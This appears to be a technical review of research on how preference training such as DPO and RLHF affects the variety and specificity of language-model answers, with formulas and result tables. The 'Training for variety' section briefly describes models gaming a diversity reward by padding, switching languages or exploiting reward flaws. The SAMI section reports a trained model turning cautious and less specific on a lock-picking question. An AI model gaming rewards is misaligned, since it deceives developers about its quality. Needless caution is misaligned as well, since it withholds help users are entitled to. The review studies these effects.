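In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's Instruct version and with three stages of Tulu 3, at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the trained models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models' answers. Seven was also the base models' most common choice, but by a much smaller margin, so training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

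The games were rock paper scissors and a form of hide and seek in which the model picks a hiding place. The opponent had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
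| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3, supervised training only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

DPO lowered the supervised Tulu model's score in both games and at both model sizes. These models share a base model and a training recipe, so comparing them gives better evidence that preference training reduces variety than comparing finished products would.

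West and Potts also held a small poetry contest with human judges. The base models wrote the most original poems in every case, while the trained models wrote more pleasant ones. A pleasant, conventional poem may be close to what people mean by a generic one. But answering with the number 7 is no less informative than answering with 4, so the rest of the experiment is evidence only about predictability.

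### Time is a river

The most widely discussed recent claim about sameness is that answers are similar across different models as well as across repeated samples from one model. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and drew 50 answers to each from 25 leading models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models independently produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

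Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, questioned what these similarity scores mean. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme, but Jiang and colleagues describe those pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. The answers do converge, but less than the original comparison suggested.

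Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the original paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. They had a language model label what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 new responses. In 2,150 responses that the original team shared, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the responses still varied little, since most compared time to a river.

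People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might repeat one another too. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Instructing the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and this increase was not statistically significant.

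The river is an unimaginative and unvaried answer to a request for a metaphor about time, but it isn't generic, because it would make no sense as an answer to most other requests. The experiments also compare only finished models, not earlier checkpoints, so they can't show which stage of training made the models alike.

### Counting only the good answers

A base model can score well on diversity by writing nonsense. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore proposed a measure called effective semantic diversity, which gives credit only for variety among acceptable outputs. In its simplest form it is

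number of different valid outputs / number of outputs generated

One study tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at several stages of training on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results.

Preference-trained models had higher effective diversity than base or supervised models on both kinds of task, but often had lower diversity on ordinary measures that ignore quality. To see how both can be true, suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which 4 are valid and all 4 are different. A trained model also writes 16, of which 14 are valid but only 7 of those are different. The trained model's valid programs are more repetitive, but its effective diversity is 7/16, compared with 4/16 for the base model. Shypula and colleagues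 also found in their programming data that valid programs became more alike, but the increase in their number more than made up for it.

This measure is more relevant to a user who wants ten usable ideas, but less suited to testing whether training narrows a model, because gains in competence can hide the narrowing. The clearest example is the version for stories, which multiplies the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality score of each. If training doubled both quality scores and left the similarity unchanged, the result would quadruple. The finding is therefore compatible with the losses in Olmo 3. Both sets of researchers also agree that some narrowing remains among valid or correct outputs.

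### How varied should the answers be?

A model can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with that of the people it is supposed to imitate. Their basic quantity is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same. Dividing the model's collision probability by the human one gives a ratio that is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much and below 1 if it varies too much. Here are two invented yes-or-no survey questions:

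| People who say yes | Model's answers that are yes | Human collision probability | Model's collision probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large social surveys, three of the four models repeated themselves too much, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 (too little repetition) to 1.64 (too much). Supervised training on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

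They also derived a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

|model's collision probability − human collision probability| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

A model that predicts the distribution of human answers closely enough must also give answers with nearly the same variety. The KL divergence here measures distance from human answers, not from a reference model. The result suggests that supervised training does not inherently narrow a model's answers and that developers can reverse narrowing with suitable data. It doesn't show what caused the errors in the original models, because they had already been through several stages of training.

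*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) measured the distance between model and human responses in an embedding space. When a model had first been trained on human responses, DPO moved its responses away from them in all four settings. When DPO started from the unchanged model, it moved the responses closer to human ones in three of the four. The effect of a preference loss thus depends on where the model starts, as it did in Olmo 3. Preference training targets the answers that people prefer, which evidently differ from the answers that people typically write, so a departure from human variety is not always a fault.

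### Default answers and answers on request

Narrow default answers would matter less if users could easily get different ones. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examined whether this is still possible after training. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then tested them with a neutral question and with an explicit instruction to answer from a given side.

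Dierking and colleagues applied supervised training to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to the GPT model and RLHF to Llama. All three methods made the trained side dominate answers to neutral questions, which they call default collapse. The models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. Both effects grew with more training and, for DPO and RLHF, with a weaker KL penalty. They extended to topics outside the training data and to free-form answers, although these stayed steerable for longer.

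The loss of steerability is the closest of these findings to a loss of information. When steering failed on a multiple-choice question, the model gave the same answer whichever side the instructions named, so the answer carried no information about the instructions. The answer need not be bland, since a model that always recommends putting one's own career first is taking a definite position.

In most of these failures, the models could also no longer recognize which option matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues took Llama checkpoints whose steerability had fallen to nearly zero and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the default mostly stayed the same. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. But the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training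 had suppressed steerability more than destroyed it.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately used an extreme training signal. Every preference label normally favoured the same side, whereas real datasets mix many topics and values. They say that their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models. Their results show that one-sided training can cause this damage, but they don't show how much of it ordinary preference training causes.

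### Specificity before and after training

None of this work directly tests whether answers become more generic. A direct test would give the same prompts to one model before and after preference training, then compare the average PMI of the answers or have judges rate how specific each answer is to its prompt. No such test was found, nor was a before-and-after count of hedging in answers to ordinary questions.

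*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) reports a "meaningfulness" score, which comes closest to measuring informativeness. The score rose modestly after reinforcement learning, less than the other scores did, possibly because it was already high. But it was one of the reward metrics, so its rise partly shows that the training worked as intended. Annotators preferred the trained model's answers in 72% of comparisons and the original's in 10%, but they may have been responding to politeness or safety, which the training also targeted.

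General quality ratings also suggest that preference training does not make answers less informative. On WildBench, a test based on real user requests, Olmo 3's score rose from −2.0 for the base model to 6.1 for the final Instruct version. A model that answered everything with "it depends" would presumably not have improved this much. However, a base model is easy to beat because it often fails to answer the request at all, and AI judges can rate vague text too highly.

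A shift toward hedging seems most likely on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. The Instruct version's answers no longer contradicted one another more than they agreed, so they apparently covered a narrower range of positions. The model could be giving a firm opinion or saying that every question has many sides, and the measure would be the same either way. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so anyone could find out by reading the answers.

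## Does a reference model prevent the pull towards likely answers?

A reference model removes the pull towards likely answers from DPO's score but not from the trained model. A response doesn't score higher for having been likely before training, but the trained model still samples from its own probabilities, and the optimal solution to the KL-regularised objective includes the reference distribution as a factor. A stock reply therefore keeps its initial advantage in probability unless differences in reward outweigh it. Researchers largely accept this formula but disagree about whether the remaining advantage is a fault and whether it explains the loss of variety in practice.

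### DPO's ratio and PMI

DPO's score is β times a log ratio that looks a lot like PMI:

DPO ratio = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

PMI = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

PMI subtracts the log-probability of the response without the prompt, whereas the DPO ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability of the response given the same prompt. The latter reflects relevance as well as popularity, so subtracting it removes both. Before training, the generic and specific replies to the tenant both have a DPO ratio of 0, although their PMIs are 2 and 25.

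Applying the definition of PMI to each model shows what the ratio measures after training:

DPO ratio = change in PMI + change in the log of the response prior

Suppose training makes "It depends on your contract and on local law" 3 nats more likely after every prompt than it was under the reference model. The response's DPO ratio rises to 3, while its PMI stays at 2. At the optimum, the ratio is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), so it measures how well a response scores compared with the reference model's other responses to that prompt, and it favours specific replies only as far as the judges do.

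### A 60% majority

Suppose the reference model has only two replies for the tenant and gives the generic one 80% of the time. If 60% of judges prefer the specific reply, its reward under Bradley-Terry is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The odds of the specific reply at the optimum are then

(0.2 / 0.8) × 1.5^(1/β)

The table gives the specific reply's share at the optimum for different values of β.

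| β | 60% prefer the specific reply | Judges evenly split | 60% prefer the generic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| 0.29 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.226 | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 20% | 0.4% |

At β = 1, the specific reply is still less likely than the other one, even though most judges prefer it. At β = 0.1, the other reply almost never appears. Setting β to 0.226 reproduces the 60% preference, but only for this pair. If the two replies had started with equal probabilities in the reference model, the specific reply would end up at 86% with the same β. When the judges are evenly split, the specific reply stays at 20% for every value of β.

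The right share may not be 60%. If the specific reply is better advice, every tenant should get it, and a low β is an advantage. Matching the judges makes more sense when people reasonably want different things.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat the mismatch as a bias in the training goal. The bias comes from the reference model, so it remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If the reference model gives one of two responses almost all the probability, the trained model may barely reflect the preferences of people who favor the other, which they call preference collapse.

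Their alternative, preference matching, requires that

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum covers all possible responses y′. In the example, this gives the specific reply 60%. Xiao and colleagues then ask which regulariser R produces this solution when training maximises the average of r(x, y) + R(π(y|x)). At the optimum, shifting a little probability between responses gains nothing, so the following sum must be the same for every response:

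r + R(π) + π R′(π)

Under preference matching, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of π R(π), and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ average to constants, so only −log π affects the solution, and its average is the entropy. By the theorem, a regulariser produces preference matching if and only if it has this form, provided that the model can represent any distribution and training finds the best one. The resulting objective is the maximum-entropy objective that Çağatan and Akgün found at the core of SimPO, with the weight on entropy fixed at 1.

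Like that goal, it treats gibberish and English alike before the reward is counted. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its text had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore developed a conditional version that applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Whole responses are hardly ever that probable, so the rule presumably applies to individual tokens, but the theorem for the conditional version is about whole responses.

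The experiments used a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For each test prompt, the trained model produced two responses, and the researchers compared its relative probabilities for the two with the reward model's preference. The table shows the mismatch between them, measured as KL divergence, for OPT-1.3B at β = 1, the value the theory requires.

| Training | Mismatch | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
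|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| Conditional matching, threshold 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |
| Conditional matching, threshold 0.3 | 0.97 | 257 | 7.94 | 1.20 |
| Conditional matching, threshold 0.1 | 1.10 | 256 | 20.82 | 0.60 |

Matching improved by up to 24% here, and by 29% on Llama 2 7B. The largest improvement Xiao and colleagues report, 41%, was at β = 0.1. But at that setting they first multiply the reward model's scores by ten, which raises the target for a 60% preference to 98%.

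Entropy fell in every conditional run, even though the method rewards entropy, so better preference matching did not make the output more varied. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on responses that were already probable.

The experiments also compare exact strings, which makes collapse look worse than it is. The reference model usually favoured one of two random responses overwhelmingly, and Xiao and colleagues suspect this was partly because the responses differed in length. As with the two deposit replies, a 99-to-1 preference between two strings doesn't mean that 99% of the model's answers take one side.

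### The likelihood reward inside the KL penalty

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y|x)

The second part is a likelihood reward from a frozen model. On its own it would make the model put all its probability on one response, but the entropy term balances it, so with no other reward the optimum is the reference model itself. A developer could weight the two parts separately. With weight α on entropy and λ on likelihood, the optimum becomes

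π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(λ/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α)

In the example with a 60% majority and α = 1, the specific reply gets 27% at λ = 1, 43% at λ = 0.5 and 60% at λ = 0. If the rewards are equal, it gets 20%, 33% and 50%. Lowering λ directly reduces the generic reply's initial advantage, which lowering β can't do when the rewards are equal, but it also weakens protection against gibberish. The conditional version of preference matching applies this idea selectively, dropping the likelihood term only where the reference model already assigns the text high probability.

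According to the same work, the KL penalty prevents collapse because every response with some probability under the reference model keeps some after training. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be too small for anyone ever to see the response.

### Collapse by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect training would often produce a model with little variety. They call a solution multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability, and they identify two common situations in which the optimal solution is not multimodal.

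In the first case, rewards differ slightly and the penalty is weak. If two responses start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes one of them more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus of the same size has the same problem.

In the second case, several responses earn the same reward, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do. Their relative probabilities at the optimum are then the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, because the optimum preserves any existing imbalance without making it worse. This case is the more relevant one for generic answers, though, because a stock reply that starts out more likely than the alternatives stays more likely whenever judges see no difference between them.

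Changing the type of penalty doesn't solve this second problem. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Researchers often describe forward KL as better at covering many possibilities. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where R(y) is the reward and Λ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their original ratio. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a wider family of divergences. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, on the other hand, regard the type of divergence as a neglected key to preserving diversity. The two views could both be right, because an analysis of the optimum doesn't rule out differences between penalties in training that stops before reaching it.

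The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good responses. It sets a quality threshold and takes as its anchor z the response above the threshold that the reference model finds most likely. Every response above the threshold then receives the reward

R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The bonus cancels the likelihood part of the KL penalty, so all the good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the example, the specific reply earns an extra β ln 4, which makes it as likely as the generic one. Under MARA, a stock reply and a detailed one get the same probability if both pass the threshold. Differences in quality above the threshold have no effect, so the results depend heavily on where a developer sets it.

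GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on Qwen3-1.7B with real chatbot requests, using one reward model for training and another for evaluation. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table includes the number of functionally distinct answers and the diversity of embeddings.

| Training | Reward from the second model | Distinct answers | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
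| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the reward on the second model and the variety of word sequences, but not the diversity of meaning, which stayed below that of the untrained model. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version's lead seems likely to be more than noise. In drug discovery, where the goal is many different high-scoring molecules, MARA raised the yield by about 4% to 12%.

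### Blaming expected reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem in the learning process. A model that maximises average reward learns more from outcomes it samples more often. For a simple softmax model, they prove that

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the advantage of outcome i, its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls further ahead.

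A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a question has two equally correct answers, A with a probability of 40% and B with 20%, and the model answers wrongly the other 40% of the time. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. If we follow the equation until wrong answers fall to 1%, A rises to 88% and B falls to 11%. A starts out twice as likely as B and ends up about eight times as likely, even though both get the same reward.

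Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty only opposes it. This conclusion goes further than their proof. If every outcome gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and there is no drift. When wrong answers exist, the drift slows as they disappear. The derivation also contains no KL penalty, although the paper says the equation holds with one. A penalty would add a pull back towards the reference model's ratio.

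The correction, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by its current probability. In practice, the algorithm uses the outcome's frequency within a group of samples as the probability. If 8 of 10 samples give the generic reply and 2 give the specific one, and each earns a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.25 and 5. In the simple model, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

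This works well when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. It fits Bradley-Terry rewards poorly because only the differences between them matter. In the 60% example, rewards of 1 and 1.41 would give the specific reply 58%, but rewards of 10 and 10.41, which express the same preference, would give it 51%.

Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, and measured the share of valid solutions the model found. FlowRL is another method designed to spread probability according to reward.

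| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, though 43.9% was the best of 15 settings on the causal puzzles. With groups of only 4 samples, the method found 17.6%, hardly more than GRPO. The method would be harder to apply to free text, where nearly every response is a different string. Each would count as equally rare, so the scaling would change nothing unless the responses were first grouped by meaning.

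Both papers also tested their remedies on molecules, but those results aren't comparable. On a task that has the same name in both papers, the same baseline algorithm found 5,433 good molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment and 1 in Sinha and colleagues'.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) argued earlier that training on reward alone makes the distribution collapse, and that a KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. On that view, two replies with equal rewards should keep the odds the starting model gave them, because the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Xiao and colleagues call the same result a bias. Which view is right depends on whether a reply's frequency in the training text is a reason to give it,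 and mathematics can't settle that.

If the optimum explains the loss of variety, two equally good answers should keep their original probability ratio during training, but if the learning process explains it, the more common answer should become more likely relative to the other.

Small simulations support the first account. In one, GX-Chen and colleagues used two groups of good responses, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the preferred group changes at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. In another, the good responses had equal rewards, and their relative probabilities stayed about the same.

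Their language model experiment fits less well. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with equal rewards for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but some settled on 2. At the optimum, 1 would still be more likely than 2, so the optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2. The process that Sinha and colleagues describe, combined with chance differences early in training, could explain them. Many MARA runs, by contrast, produced the two numbers almost equally often.

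A grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. If the entropy bonus acted on whole paths, the optimal policy would send 83% of attempts to the first destination. GRPO found both destinations early in training but ended up sending nearly 100% of attempts to the first.

An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) suggests how the two accounts fit together. A model falls short of the best achievable objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimum. Suppose the optimum gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. At β = 0.001, a model that always gives the first answer falls short by only 0.0002 in units of reward, and one that always gives the second falls short by 0.0016. The penalty therefore favors the first outcome,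 but so weakly that the learning process probably determines which one occurs. With a strong penalty and long training, the optimum should matter more.

Both remedies raise the reward of good answers that are rare, so their success doesn't settle whether a reference model prevents the pull towards likely answers. A more informative test would be to train a language model with a strong KL penalty on equally rewarded answers and track the ratio of their probabilities until training converges.

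### Training for variety

Some methods specify the desired mix of answers directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) takes a target distribution over answers, counts how often each appears among the model's samples, and derives a reward from the mismatch. The target doesn't have to come from a reward model, as it does in preference matching, but someone has to choose it. The method also needs safeguards for probabilities of zero. With forward KL, for example, the calculation fails if the model never gives an answer that the target includes.

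Dierking and colleagues extend the idea to free text. A developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and an AI judge identifies the perspective in each response. In theory, the method changes only the balance between perspectives and leaves the KL-regularised optimum unchanged within each one, so a stock phrase could still dominate the answers from one perspective. In their experiments, the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the mix of perspectives on another closer to its target.

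*Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to give a different response for each numbered mode, and rewards diversity only in outputs that pass a quality threshold based on a frozen reference model. Without such a threshold, a model can earn the reward by switching languages, padding its answers or going off topic. *SAGE* keeps the KL penalty because removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, but it adjusts the reference distribution using signals such as the model's uncertainty. This is more targeted than strengthening the whole penalty. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, strengthening the penalty removed nearly all the gain in constraints met.

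Most of these methods compare responses to the same prompt, so they can increase variety without making the answers more specific.

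## Does rewarding mutual information produce more specific answers?

A more specific answer depends more on the prompt, and mutual information measures that dependence. When researchers trained small models on a form of it, AI judges found that the answers suited individual users better. The benefit was less consistent in larger models, and none of the experiments measured how generic the answers to ordinary questions were. Several methods that use the name "mutual information" measure information about something other than the prompt, so the name can mislead.

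### Information about what?

Three methods use mutual information, each between a different pair of variables. SAMI (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*) uses a set of written principles and the response. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the response and its label as chosen or rejected. RMiPO (Liao and colleagues) uses the prompt and the response, and is the only one of the three that directly subtracts the response prior.

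A bland answer can score well if the reward measures mutual information between the answer and the principle it follows, rather than between the answer and the question. For example, if the principle is to be brief, a reader could infer a lot about it from "It depends" but almost nothing about the question.

One method penalises mutual information between the prompt and the response. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) replaces DPO's reference model with a distribution ζ(y) that does not depend on the prompt. The best choice of ζ is the model's response distribution averaged over prompts, and the KL penalty then equals the mutual information. The goal is to earn reward while using as little information about the prompt as possible.

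With that choice, the method, called MI-DPO, scores a response in proportion to log π(y|x) − log ζ(y), which is its PMI. Yet the optimal policy multiplies ζ(y) by a factor that grows with the reward. If judges like both replies to the tenant equally, the generic one's log-probability is 41 nats higher, compared with 18 under DPO. Tutunov and colleagues show that other choices of ζ, most of which do depend on the prompt, recover DPO, SimPO and several related methods.

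### SAMI: following written principles

SAMI needs no preference labels. A language model writes principles, such as being concise, and their opposites, and a program combines these into short constitutions. For each query, the model in training writes one response under each of two constitutions. It then computes the probability of both responses under both constitutions, and training raises the probabilities of responses paired with the constitution they were written under, relative to those of the mismatched pairs.

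For a response y_j written under constitution c_j, the objective averages two terms:

log [π(y_j|x, c_j) / average over k of π(y_j|x, c_k)]

log [π(y_j|x, c_j) / average over k of π(y_k|x, c_j)]

The first term compares the likelihood of one response under different constitutions, so how likely the response is in general cancels out. If a reply has a log-likelihood of −12 under its own constitution and −14 under the other, the term is 0.57. If the reply is equally likely under both, the term is 0. With two constitutions, the term can't exceed 0.69.

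The second term compares different responses under one constitution, so how common a response is in general can affect the comparison. Its derivation assumes that the responses are equally probable when averaged over constitutions, but a short stock reply and a long specific one usually have different probabilities.

The query appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each fraction. SAMI therefore rewards a response for fitting the principles, but the objective doesn't measure whether the response would also fit many other queries.

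Fränken and colleagues trained base language models for three rounds and had GPT-4 judge which response followed the principles better. They corrected the dialogue results for length.

| Model and task | Wins against its starting version | Wins against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, helpfulness queries | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, harmlessness queries | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | 71% | 47% |
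| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | 63% | 65% |

Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model, wrote the principles used for the summaries in the table. Principles from the much stronger Claude Opus gave similar results. A third experiment used Llama 3 70B and a more varied set of twenty principles, which included writing like a pirate. When the model reasoned before summarising, it won 68% of comparisons on the principles it had trained on and 67% on five new ones.

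These are good results for so little training. The last round took only six gradient steps in the first two experiments. But the results measure how well the model follows principles rather than how specific its answers are. When asked how to pick a lock, the original Mistral model began to list tools and steps, while the trained one recommended a locksmith. The trained model's answer fits the constitution, but it is more cautious and less specific to the question.

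### InfoPO: information about the label

Xiao and colleagues start from the observation that DPO's loss is already an estimate of mutual information. A standard estimator called InfoNCE asks how well a score can pick out a genuine pair from mismatched ones. If the pairs are responses with their labels and the score is DPO's log ratio, InfoNCE gives the DPO loss exactly. InfoPO keeps the goal but switches to a different estimator, NWJ, which leads to

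L_InfoPO = −log π(chosen|x) + π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)

The first part is the supervised term that CPO and ORPO also use. The second part starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the rejected response loses probability. Its gradient with respect to that response's log-probability shrinks at the same rate, so once the log-probability has fallen by 3 nats, the gradient is 5% of its original size. This should limit likelihood displacement, and in the training curves the chosen responses still lost some probability, but less than under DPO.

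| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.5% | 38.7% | 12.5% | 21.8% |
| SimPO | 20.3% | 31.5% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
| SLiC | 13.7% | 48.8% | 8.9% | 33.7% |
| CPO | 8.1% | 46.9% | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| InfoPO | 26.6% | 49.1% | 21.6% | 32.1% |

SLiC and CPO do about as well as InfoPO on the mathematics problems. Both have a supervised term, which probably explains most of the gain over DPO there. That term can't explain the AlpacaEval results, where SLiC and CPO do badly.

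None of this bears directly on generic answers, because the loss never compares a response's probability with and without the prompt.

### RMiPO: a margin set by PMI

RMiPO keeps SimPO's length-normalised likelihoods as the scores and changes only the margin, which now differs from pair to pair:

γ = 0.3 + 1.3 × exp(−max(0, ΔPMI))

ΔPMI is the PMI of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, both computed under the model being trained. The margin is 1.6 when ΔPMI is 0, 0.78 at 1 nat, 0.48 at 2 nats and 0.31 at 5 nats. Liao and colleagues reason that the responses in a pair with a large gap are already easy to tell apart, so training should focus on the ambiguous pairs.

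Surprisingly, the push towards the chosen response is strongest when that response is the less informative of the two, because that is when the margin is largest. In the tenant's deposit example, the margin is 0.3 if the judge picks the specific reply and 1.6 if it picks the generic one. With β = 2, the weights on the pair are as follows.

| At the start of training | SimPO, γ = 1 | RMiPO |
|---|---|---|
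| Weight if judges choose the specific reply | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Weight if judges choose the generic reply | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Share of judges who must choose the generic reply before the average update favours it | 58% | 49% |

RMiPO's margin removes the advantage that SimPO gives specific answers, so its loss includes PMI without rewarding specificity. If the judge prefers a boilerplate answer, that answer's low PMI causes RMiPO to push the model harder toward it.

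The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, including versions of RMiPO with a wider and a narrower range of margins.

| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| SimPER | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO, margin 0.3 to 1.6 | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| RMiPO, margin 0 to 2 | 38.5% | 50.4% |
| RMiPO, margin 1.0 to 1.2 | 36.9% | 47.5% |

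SimPER raises the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities and lowers that of the rejected one. It uses no PMI, no reference model and no margin, so if the popularity-bias account is right, it should be at least as prone to generic replies as SimPO. But it scored within 0.6 points of RMiPO on both models.

In the last row, the margin stays between 1.0 and 1.2, so PMI can barely change it. That version still beat SimPO by 4.8 points on Mistral and 2.8 on Llama, so much of RMiPO's lead over SimPO must come from something other than PMI. The Mistral figures for DPO and SimPO are identical to those in the *SimPO* paper, which suggests that Liao and colleagues reused them. Differences between the two set-ups could therefore explain part of the lead.

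PMI may still help a little. Widening the range improved both models, and removing the mutual-information signal lowered Llama's scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following by about 0.4 to 1.9 points.

After training, most of Llama's margins were close to 1.4, which corresponds by the formula to a PMI lead of only 0.17 nats. The chosen answer in a typical pair was therefore, by the model's estimate, hardly more informative about the prompt than the rejected one. Mistral's margins of about 0.4 imply a lead of 2.6 nats.

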